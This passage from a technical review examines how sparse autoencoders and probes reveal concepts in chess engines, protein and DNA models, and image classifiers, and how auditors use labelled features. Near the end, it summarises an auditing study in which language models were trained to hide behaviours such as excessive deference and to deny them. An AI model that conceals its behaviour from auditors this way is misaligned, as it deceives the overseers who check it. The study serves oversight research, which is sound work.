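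However, Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have specified it beforehand. Their example is "surprise", a familiar concept that a researcher might not have expected to predict clicks. A concept in $M - H$ has to be new to the whole field, and an SAE contains no information about what the field knows.

### From AlphaZero's plans to concept vectors

AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it chooses a move. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that explain why this search ranks one sequence of moves above another, whereas McGrath and colleagues' concepts did not cover plans of several moves. An earlier paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes the method at greater length.

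They began with positions from AlphaZero's own games in which two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, which means that the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker. Starting from these disagreements directs the method towards things that AlphaZero learned late in training. For each position, the researchers took the line of play that the search chose and a line that it rejected, leaving out pairs that it rated about equally. They then looked for the vector $\mathbf{v}$ that solves

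$$\min \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}^{T}\mathbf{z}_t^{+} \ge \mathbf{v}^{T}\mathbf{z}_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_t^{+}$ holds the activations of one layer after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $\mathbf{z}_t^{-}$ holds those for the rejected line. The product $\mathbf{v}^{T}\mathbf{z}$ measures how strongly the concept is present, so it has to be at least as strong in the chosen line at every step. The L1 norm keeps $\mathbf{v}$ sparse, as in the AlphaZero probes. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequalities as printed, so a working version also has to rule that out, for instance by requiring a minimum difference.)

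Some plans prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. For these, the researchers reversed the inequality, because the rejected line contains more of the concept. They also compared the chosen line with rejected lines that branch off later, which adds inequalities and leaves fewer vectors that satisfy them all.

The method was checked on labelled concepts. At the main layer studied, the inequalities held for 99% of test examples when the concept was a type of piece, 92% when it was a strategic theme, and 76% when it was one of Stockfish's functions. For the pieces, ten labelled examples often sufficed.

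An unlabelled plan is harder. The layer has 16,384 activations, so some vector will probably satisfy the inequalities from a single position even if the two lines differ for no particular reason. Schut and colleagues expected many of their vectors to represent known concepts or to apply to only one position, so they applied two filters.

### Teachability and novelty

The researchers counted a vector as a concept only if another agent could learn from it. For each vector, they collected prototypes, which are other positions where the vector separates the chosen line from a rejected one. As the student, they used the latest version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to imitate the finished program on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

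As a control, the researchers trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the published examples, the student learned much more from the prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set of them, it reached a level that would have taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play.

This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors. Schut and colleagues link that figure to the 20% rule, so many vectors may have failed because no saved version disagreed often enough, rather than because teaching had no effect. A concept can also pass the filter without being advanced. The student in the published examples had trained for only 16,000 steps, and king safety and mobility became important only after that point in McGrath and colleagues' study. If the two training runs were similar, the student still had to learn things that any club player knows.

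The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, mostly grandmasters', through AlphaZero's network. From each set of activations they calculated basis directions, $\mathbf{u}_i^{a}$ for AlphaZero's games and $\mathbf{u}_i^{h}$ for the human ones. The novelty score compares how well $k$ directions from each set can reconstruct the concept vector:

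$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert\mathbf{v}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\mathbf{u}_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert\mathbf{v}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\mathbf{u}_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

If the human directions leave an error of 0.30 and AlphaZero's leave 0.25, the score is 0.05. A vector passed if its score was positive for every value of $k$ the researchers tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the vectors that had survived the teachability filter. Of every 1,000 original candidates, 24 passed the teachability filter, and 17 or 18 passed both.

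### What four grandmasters can show

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player worked on three or four concepts. For each concept, the player tried four puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published scores do not identify the players.

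| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

(The preprint gives 44% for the fourth player's second score, which would be 7 of 16.)

All four players improved. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which seems too small. If each change is a whole number of puzzles, this pattern and average imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is still more than twice that minimum, but the evidence is weaker if we count only rises and falls. If the two were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as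 eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

Even a real improvement has several possible explanations. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random, so the later ones were not systematically easier, but with only four puzzles per concept, luck could easily have affected the scores. The bigger problem is that the study had no control group. After seeing AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster may have learned to look for slow, strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think that players of this strength look for such moves anyway.

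The researchers also trained the student networks on random positions as a control, but the grandmasters had no equivalent. Each grandmaster could study AlphaZero's solutions for one concept and then take the final test on another, so the researchers would not need to recruit more players of world-championship strength. Without such a control, the results show that these players found more of AlphaZero's moves after a short period of study, but not that they had learned the particular concepts.

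### Absent from human games

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for a concept before studying it and two of four afterwards. In one of the early puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn move weakens the black king's position enough for a queen sacrifice to work later in one line. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepares to advance a pawn that shelters its own king, a plan the grandmaster called "not natural".

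Schut and colleagues point out that provoking a pawn weakness with a bishop is an old idea, and they concede that it is not obvious what the puzzles have in common. When they estimated how the concept's vector relates to vectors for known concepts, the strongest links were to "space" and "recapture". The novelty may lie in how AlphaZero combines familiar ideas, or in the positions where it applies them.

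The novelty score cannot show whether human players already understand a plan, because it only compares the positions that occur in two sets of games. A grandmaster may know about a plan but avoid it because it is too risky or too slow. Schut and colleagues note that humans often choose safer moves or quicker wins because they have limited time and energy, whereas AlphaZero's training does not reward it for finishing early.

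The comparison also favours AlphaZero's games. The vectors come from positions in those games, so directions calculated from the same games should fit them better on average, even when the concept is familiar. One way to test the filter would be to restrict the human games to those played before, say, 1900, and check whether it accepts ideas that players developed later and rejects older ones.

Schut and colleagues have some broader evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack. At the main layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games span 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. The raw board positions span almost equal numbers, 728 and 730, so greater variety on the board does not explain the gap. But the 5% gap does not show whether the extra directions are useful concepts.

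*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) extended the comparison of chosen and rejected lines to SAEs for Leela Chess Zero. Training pushes one part of the dictionary towards features that both lines share and the other part towards features that differ between them. The two features Poupart describes more closely seem to concern the protection of pieces, including the king, and threats by rooks, both familiar ideas. A probe trained on all the features distinguished chosen from rejected lines with an F1 of only 0.58, so the features probably capture little of what makes a plan good.

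### Missing records in protein databases

When a protein feature is active where the database has no label, the most likely explanation may be a missing record, as with Simon and Zou's Nudix feature. Another of their features is active on a stretch of about 80 amino acids in Peptidase S1 domains, which belong to a large family of protein-cutting enzymes. It is also active on a protein whose Peptidase S1 domain is listed in InterPro but missing from Swiss-Prot.

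In a third case, the feature is active next to the places where certain bacterial enzymes, the glycosyltransferases, bind magnesium and a sugar compound. Swiss-Prot describes most of the proteins that activate it as glycosyltransferases but marks no binding sites on them. One protein does have marked sites, and Simon and Zou used the position of those sites relative to the feature's activity to propose sites on the others. No database confirms the proposed sites, so they remain predictions until someone tests them.

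Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) automated such finds in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*. They compared 10,240 SAE features with more than 20 sources of annotation, instead of Swiss-Prot alone. They also aligned the parts of protein structures where a feature is active, to check whether it responds to the same shape each time. A language model then wrote descriptions. They found at least 491 missing labels from CATH, a database that classifies protein domains by structure and evolutionary relationships. They also found 615 features (6%) that respond to consistent shapes in uncharacterised proteins from environmental DNA, and used these features to match at least 8,077 of these proteins to characterised ones.

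These results are useful, but most of them extend known concepts to more proteins. All 491 missing labels are for shapes that CATH already includes. Such gaps are very common. *CATHe* describes a neural network that learned to assign CATH categories from a protein language model's activations. The network labelled 4.62 million domains that were in Pfam, a database of protein families, but had no CATH label. The two searches differed in scale, so their counts are not comparable, but the example supports Peng and colleagues' view that a classifier is a natural choice once the concept is known.

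The 8,077 matches also link new proteins to what is already known. The better candidates for new concepts are features that respond to the same shape in many proteins but match nothing in any of the 20 sources. Silberg and colleagues report that some features are more specific than any database entry and pick out parts of known domains. These parts might be new subdivisions, though a biologist would still have to find out whether they do anything distinct.

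An unmatched feature is more likely to be new where the vocabulary is small. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that by 2025 curators had entered only about 350 short functional motifs in the main database for complex organisms. Finding a motif by experiment is slow because researchers must locate regions with the same function and then align them.

Researchers can also start from a measured property and look for the features that predict it. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* did this for the melting temperatures of nanobodies, small antibody fragments. Some of the features associated with high melting temperatures correspond to known causes of stability, such as disulfide bonds. Others point to amino acids that nobody had linked to stability. These amino acids are only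 candidate causes, and experts had to interpret the features by hand.

### Unusual proteins that were not new

A protein can also look new because it differs from everything the researchers compared it with. Lindsey tested this in *Phages, protein language models, and the art of not fooling yourself* with about 600 proteins from phages (viruses that infect bacteria), none of which had a function listed in a database of phage proteins. The study used ESM-2's activations for whole proteins, not SAE features, but the question was the same. About 90 of the proteins were far from all those with known functions, and they formed 31 clusters, as undiscovered protein families might.

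However, a search of the wider protein databases found near-identical matches for 94% of the 600 proteins, with a median of 98% of their amino acids in common. It found no relatives for 32 proteins. Seven of these were among the 90 that had looked unusual, compared with about five expected by chance. Lindsey then compared the predicted structures of the 32 proteins with known structures. Six resembled known folds, and the others were too short or had no confidently predicted structure, so none was convincing evidence of a new fold.

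The result is limited because 82% of the matching entries were themselves labelled "uncharacterized" or "hypothetical". These proteins were already in a database, but nobody knew what they did, so a feature that responds to them could still represent a function without a name. Only about 10% of the matching entries listed a specific function. One of the supposedly unknown proteins was identical to FlhD, a well-studied regulator in the bacterium *E. coli*, which was missing from the phage database because that database does not cover bacterial genes.

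Researchers could run the same searches on the proteins that most strongly activate an unlabelled SAE feature. A near-identical protein with a known function would suggest an existing label. If the searches find only uncharacterised relatives, the proteins belong to a known family that may have a new function.

### Descriptions written by a language model

Searching databases for every unlabelled feature takes time. Simon and Zou instead had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describe 1,200 randomly chosen features. For each feature, Claude received a table of about 40 proteins with different levels of activation, including zero. The table listed the amino acids that activated the feature and Swiss-Prot's information about each protein, including free text that the researchers could not turn into yes-or-no concepts. Claude used the table to write a description of the feature and a one-sentence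 summary.

To test the descriptions, Simon and Zou gave Claude the Swiss-Prot information for other proteins and asked it to predict how strongly each would activate the feature. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72, so the predictions accounted for about half of the variation in a typical feature's activation. Accuracy hardly depended on how well a feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept (a correlation of 0.11). They conclude that language models can describe many features that Swiss-Prot concepts cannot label.

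The descriptions go beyond the list but are still limited to the database, because Claude had Swiss-Prot's text both when it wrote each description and when it used the description to predict activations. If a feature responds to an unknown motif that occurs only in one family of enzymes, a description that names the family would predict the activations well without mentioning the motif. The test would not reveal this, because it covered only the highest activation in each protein, not its location.

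In one published example, a feature responds to a spiral of short strands, a shape that Swiss-Prot does not annotate and that occurs in proteins with many different functions. Claude's predictions were less accurate for this feature than for two others that correspond to well-known motifs. Simon and Zou suggest that the missing annotations may be one reason.

The choice of examples probably raised the scores too. The proteins covered the full range of activation fairly evenly, whereas most proteins in a database would barely activate a specialised feature. The researchers also left out features that too few proteins activated strongly, which would exclude a new concept in a very small protein family. A harder test would give the language model only sequences and structures, without names or descriptions, and ask it to predict which amino acids activate the feature.

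### Hiding known concepts

Researchers can't score a method on unknown concepts, but they can hide known ones and check whether the method finds them. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of the vision model DINOv3 without any labels. They then compared the features with types of object, such as "person" and "toilet", that people had outlined in a separate collection of photographs. The table gives the PR-AUC of the best feature for each type, averaged across types, and the share of types for which the best feature scored at least 0.3.

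| Method | Average PR-AUC | Types of object found |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering (k-means) | 0.031 | 2.6% |
| Principal components | 0.093 | 7.9% |
| Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation | 0.088 | 7.9% |
| Standard SAE | 0.224 | 26.4% |
| Matryoshka TopK SAE | 0.389 | 57.6% |

SAEs clearly recovered more of the hidden concepts than the older methods, but the result also depended on the network. A Matryoshka TopK SAE trained on another vision model found only 9.2% of the types.

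However, Beattie and colleagues used the labels to choose their SAE. They trained SAEs with many settings and kept the one whose features best matched the labels on a training set. As with Simon and Zou's SAEs, this choice favours known concepts. A fully blind test would require choosing the SAE before looking at the labels.

Beattie and colleagues repeated the test with fish. They trained SAEs on 56,300 unlabelled pictures and evaluated them on 4,600 others with ten body parts marked. Seven of the ten parts had a feature with a score of at least 0.3. The method recovered parts that take up a lot of the images, such as heads, more accurately than rare ones.

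Their experiment with *Heliconius* butterflies is closer to real research. Two species, *H. erato* and *H. melpomene*, have evolved to resemble each other so closely that experts rely on small details of the wings to distinguish them. The researchers used pictures labelled by subspecies, with no information about these details. For each feature, they took the highest activation in each picture and calculated

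$$\text{selectivity} = 2\left|\frac{U}{n_1 n_2} - 0.5\right|$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of pictures of the two subspecies. $U$ counts the pairs, one picture from each, in which the first activates the feature more strongly. If this happens in 90% of pairs, the selectivity is 0.8. A feature that does not distinguish the subspecies scores 0, and one that separates them perfectly scores 1.

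A butterfly expert examined the five most selective features for each of three lookalike pairs. For each pair, three to five of the features matched a trait biologists already use, and the top feature always did. One feature responds to the fringe of the hindwing, and another to the position of a red patch on the forewing. The expert was a co-author, so a stricter test would mix in features with low selectivity without telling the expert which they were.

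The test counts any feature that matches no known trait as a miss, so it would also count a new trait as a miss. Beattie and colleagues say they have validated a tool and leave the search for unknown traits to future work. That search would have to begin with the misses, for example by checking whether the same difference appears in butterflies from other collections.

The same approach would work for proteins. Researchers could remove every mention of certain families from the annotations, from the data used to choose the SAE, and from any text given to a language model. They would then check whether their method flags the features for these families as promising, and whether a biologist who does not know which families were removed describes those features correctly. They could also run the method on an SAE from a model with shuffled weights to see how many features it flags when there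 is nothing to find. The removed families should include rare ones, since rare body parts were the hardest to recover in the fish pictures.

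## What labelled features give an auditor

An auditor may want to know whether a specialist model represents a given concept, which concepts produced one of its outputs, or whether it relies on something experts would not expect. Labels from an expert vocabulary are relevant to all three questions, but more useful for some than for others.

### Does the model represent a given concept?

If a feature matches a concept on held-out data, and an untrained copy of the model has no comparable feature, the model very probably represents the concept or something closely correlated with it. If no feature matches, the auditor learns much less, because the SAE may have missed the concept or spread it over many features, or the database may be missing too many true cases.

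Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a protein model does or does not represent a certain kind of binding site. If it does, there is a 40% chance that the SAE has a matching feature. If it doesn't, there is a 2% chance of a false match. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model represents the site is

$$\frac{0.5\cdot 0.40}{0.5\cdot 0.40+0.5\cdot 0.02}\approx 0.95 \quad\text{after a match,}\qquad \frac{0.5\cdot 0.60}{0.5\cdot 0.60+0.5\cdot 0.98}\approx 0.38 \quad\text{after none.}$$

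If a feature matches a term in the ontology, the model almost certainly represents that concept, while a failed match only lowers the probability from 50% to 38%. These figures are illustrative. Nobody knows the real probabilities for protein models, but sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can miss much of what linear probes find, as Karvonen and colleagues' SAEs did in chess.

Wrongly concluding that a model lacks a concept could be harmful when the concept is a biological hazard. In *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) tried both tools on Evo 2, a DNA language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained probes to recognise antibiotic-resistance genes in the genomes of microbes from mixed communities. They paired nearly every resistance gene with a control gene of similar length and chemical composition from the same genome,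 so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising the species. On new genomes, a linear probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.888, meaning it ranked a resistance gene above a control in about 89% of all possible pairs. A probe that also learned which positions to weight most heavily reached 0.977.

The researchers then searched an existing SAE with 32,768 features. Some features were more active on one type of resistance gene, but the results were less consistent than the probes'. The researchers also chose and displayed these features using the same data, so the associations are only candidates. The comparison favoured the probes because the researchers had trained them for this task, whereas others had trained the SAE on different DNA. Still, an auditor who searched only the SAE could have badly underestimated what Evo 2 represents.

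*VFUSE* (Yu and Olson, 2026) trained SAEs on RFdiffusion3, a protein design program, and looked for features associated with hazardous proteins. At the best of three layers, probes on SAE features had a ROC-AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.763 for probes on the raw activations. But scores varied by about 0.1 between test sets, and the SAE had no clear advantage at the other two layers.

Their study also shows how much related proteins can inflate such results. At the earliest layer, a probe scored 0.72 when the researchers split the proteins at random, but 0.59 when they kept related proteins together. Guessing scores 0.5, so over half of the probe's advantage over guessing came from recognising protein families. The top feature at the best layer has a ROC-AUC of 0.819, which means that when a hazardous design is paired with a harmless protein, the harmless one activates the feature more strongly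 about 18% of the time, although Yu and Olson describe their best features as active only on hazardous designs. Preliminary steering experiments had no effect on a hazard classifier's scores for the designs, so there is no evidence yet that the model uses these features.

Even a good match between a feature and an ontology term supports only the claim that the researchers tested. For example, thousands of Geneformer's features have pathway labels, but in Kendiukhov's knockdown test its features hardly reflected which genes control which others.

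### Which concepts produced this output?

To explain an output, an auditor needs evidence that the model used a concept, not just that a probe could read it. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (ICML 2026) links features to laboratory measurements. The researchers trained SAEs on ESM-2 and labelled features with annotations such as "kinase domain" and "ATP binding site". For each missense variant, which replaces one amino acid with another, they counted the positions where a labelled feature's activation fell below its level in the normal protein.

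Variants that silenced more positions also lost more protein function in deep mutational scanning, which measures the effects of many mutations. The researchers had not used these measurements to train or label the features. In five tests of kinase activity, the silenced positions were concentrated in subdomain IX, which biologists already knew was important for kinases.

This gives a biologist a named function and a location to investigate. But the researchers changed the protein rather than the feature, so the result doesn't show that ESM-2's own predictions depend on these features. A damaging mutation might also silence many features at once, labelled or not. Comparing labelled features with equally active unlabelled ones would show how much the labels add.

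*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (June 2026) feeds SAE features into a linear classifier. The researchers trained it on 3,894 microbial enzymes from 161 classes and tested it on 974 others.

| Method | Correct class |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier on sequence fragments of three amino acids | 57.3% |
| Linear classifier on each protein's 64 most active SAE features | 78.9% |
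| BLASTp, which looks for a similar known protein | 80.5% |
| Linear classifier on the 64 features plus the strengths of all features | 85.6% |

BLASTp found no similar protein for 123 of the test enzymes, and each of these counted as an error. When it found one, it was right about 92% of the time, so the features are most useful for enzymes without known relatives.

GPT-5's descriptions of the features didn't affect these scores, because the classifier received only their activations. The study doesn't test a classifier on ESM-C's raw activations, so it is unclear whether the SAE improved accuracy.

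The researchers used the descriptions afterwards to explain what distinguishes each broad type of enzyme. They ranked features by mutual information, the amount by which knowing the feature $F$ reduces uncertainty about the type $Y$:

$$I(F;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid F)$$

For hydrolases, which use water to split molecules, the top feature's description mentions the catalytic triad, a well-known arrangement of three amino acids. That is plausible, but its mutual information is only 0.025. Hydrolases make up 22.6% of the enzymes, so the uncertainty about whether an enzyme is a hydrolase is

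$$H(Y) = -0.226\ln 0.226 - 0.774\ln 0.774 \approx 0.53$$

and the feature removes about 5% of it. The classifier must rely on many other features too.

An auditor could get a better explanation from the same classifier. Its score for class $c$ is

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_i w_{ci} f_i$$

so each term $w_{ci} f_i$ is exactly what feature $i$ contributes to the score for one enzyme. A list of the largest terms would explain that prediction if the descriptions were accurate, although the researchers acknowledge that GPT-5 may have made errors. The list would explain the added classifier, however, and not ESM-C itself.

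Lin and colleagues studied a position in which White can checkmate by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. Leela Chess Zero, playing without search, gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7. To find out why, the researchers ablated the active features one at a time and recorded how the probability of each move changed. They then used the same method to test how the most influential features affected one another.

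Some labels passed a demanding test. One feature marks squares that an opposing rook defends along its rank. It was inactive on h7 because a knight blocked the rook. When Lin and colleagues copied the feature's activation to h7, as if the rook defended that square, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%, as expected from the label.

More surprisingly, the most influential feature detects White's own pawns. Ablating it on g2 raised the probability of the mate to 90.6%, and removing the pawn from the board had almost the same effect (91.7%).

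| Move | Original probability | After ablation | Change in the model's raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 90.6% | +1.49 |
| Pawn takes g7, check | 35.8% | 1.2% | −3.05 |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.3% | −4.19 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that Leela gave too much weight to defence, which made it less sensitive to an immediate win. The raw scores allow another explanation. The score for the mate rose, but the scores for the other two moves fell by two to three times as much. Without the pawn, White's king is more exposed, so those two moves may really be worse.

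The later steps of the proposed explanation also have much smaller effects. Ablating the pawn feature reduced the activation of a "queen exchange" feature by 37%. But when the researchers suppressed the "queen exchange" feature directly, and more strongly than ablating it would, the mate gained only 3.6 of the 62 percentage points. The pawn label is accurate and the ablation shows that the feature matters, but we don't know why it matters so much.

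### Is the model relying on something unexpected?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from image models that learned a shortcut, a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues audited a melanoma classifier in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025). Their vocabulary combined the ABCDE rule that dermatologists use (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving) with known artefacts such as rulers and band-aids. Their program labels a neuron by comparing text descriptions with the image patches that activate it most.

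The program found neurons for red skin and band-aids that were important for the answer "not melanoma". The ABCDE rule alone would not have supplied these labels. They were available because earlier studies had reported the same artefacts.

The labelled neurons were also only part of the problem. Removing 40 of them from the 512-neuron layer made the classifier only slightly less sensitive to artefacts, and adding a red tint still lowered its accuracy on non-melanoma images by over 20%. Retraining it on images with artificial artefacts reduced its sensitivity much more.

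Dreyer and colleagues found shortcuts in a general image classifier by inspecting neurons that were important for the class "ox" but matched no concept in the vocabulary. These neurons responded to palm trees, watermarks and people from India, all of which often appear in the training pictures of oxen. When the researchers generated pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, with no ox, "ox" was among the classifier's top five answers for more than half of them. The vocabulary narrowed down which neurons to inspect, but a person had to recognise the shortcuts.

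Auditors can also start without a list of concepts. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, look for unusual images or unusual patterns in a model's activations and ask experts whether these are medically valid. If not, they use the first examples to train a concept activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ and score the other images by

$$s = \mathbf{h}^{T}\mathbf{a}$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ holds an image's activations. Experts check the images with the highest scores, correct their labels, and train the vector again. Pahde and colleagues found shortcuts this way in models for skin images, gastrointestinal images, chest X-rays and heart recordings, including some they had planted themselves. Here the label comes after the discovery and helps to find other affected images. But a shortcut present in most of the data might not look unusual, and this approach could miss it.

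Another option is a very large vocabulary. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the 20,000 most common English words plus medical terms. A separate model estimates how well each word fits each picture. The method then finds a direction for each word in the audited model and calculates how strongly the model's output depends on that direction.

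The researchers tested the method by training models on artificial pictures in which a feature such as a shape usually went with one answer, then auditing them on pictures in which it usually went with the other. The method correctly identified the direction of the feature's effect in 92% of cases, while a simpler method that only compared concepts in the pictures with the model's outputs did so in 18%. The comparison left out concepts of position, such as left and right, because the new method had already failed on them, and even a vocabulary of 20,000 words does not help with concepts the method cannot find in the model.

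*ICON decomposition* estimates how much a vocabulary leaves out. It divides the variance in a layer's activations among the supplied concepts, the outcome the model should predict, and an unexplained remainder. When concepts overlap, it assigns their shared variance to the one that contributes most. In a model that predicts binge drinking from brain scans, the method identified sex as a shortcut. When the researchers retrained the model on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost about two thirds of its advantage over chance.

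In a model that predicts age from brain scans, the person's real age and 30 other concepts left about 22% of the variance in the predictions unexplained. This could be because the list is missing concepts or because the model encodes some listed concepts nonlinearly. A large unexplained share is therefore a reason to investigate, but here it also includes much of the brain-age gap, the difference between predicted and real age that researchers hope reflects disease.

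For protein and cell models, auditors also need a second vocabulary for things the model should ignore, such as species, sequence length, or the laboratory that supplied the data. They should also inspect the most influential unlabelled features, since a feature can be highly connected without a label, as in Kendiukhov's map of Geneformer.

### Do labels improve auditors' decisions?

Measuring how often labelled features help takes a controlled test that compares auditors who have them with auditors who don't. Successful audits alone can't show this, because researchers are more likely to publish successes. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on language models in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, and not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools,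 making ten guesses about the behaviour each time. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write many different openings for the audited model to continue. SAE features gave little benefit for any type of model. Some tools produced accurate evidence in separate tests but still did not help the agent, which used them too little or failed to draw the right conclusion. The SAE tool also showed only features that were active on 50 general questions, so it could easily miss a behaviour that appears only in special situations.

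No comparable test seems to exist for specialist models of proteins, genomes, chess or materials. The result for language models may not apply to them, because an auditor can question a language model in plain English but not a protein model. Labelled features might therefore be more useful for auditing specialist models.

Researchers could test whether labels help auditors by planting a shortcut in some copies of a protein model and asking biologists to identify the affected copies. One group would see features with labels, another the same features without labels, and a third only the model's inputs and outputs. Comparing the first two groups would measure the value of the vocabulary, and the unaffected copies would show how often labels cause false alarms.

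### What an audit report should state

| Item | Details to report |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Name and release, any excluded concepts, and the kinds of evidence behind the annotations |
| Coverage | Feature coverage, for all features and for live ones, and concept coverage |
| Thresholds | The activation level that counts as active, the cut-off for a match, and the method of counting recall |
| Controls | Results for an untrained model and a random dictionary, the separation of related items, and probes for important concepts with no matching feature |
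| Causal tests | The features ablated or steered, the effect expected beforehand, and the effect of control features |
| Unlabelled features | Their share of the output, and how many of the most influential ones a person inspected |

The share carried by unlabelled features needs a separate experiment, because a reconstruction test like Simon and Zou's uses all the features at once. An auditor can instead run the model with only the labelled features in one layer and calculate

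$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{labelled}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

where $L$ is the model's average prediction error with the layer set to zero, with only the labelled features, and with the original activations.

Suppose these errors are 3.0, 2.6 and 2.0. The labelled features recover 40% of the performance that the model loses without the layer. If the error with all the SAE's features is 2.05, the unlabelled features add another 55%, and the last 5% is information that the SAE failed to capture. These shares depend on which group is added first, because both groups may carry some of the same information. The auditor should therefore also run the model with only the unlabelled features. If they recover 75% on their own, the report should give both 55% and 75%.
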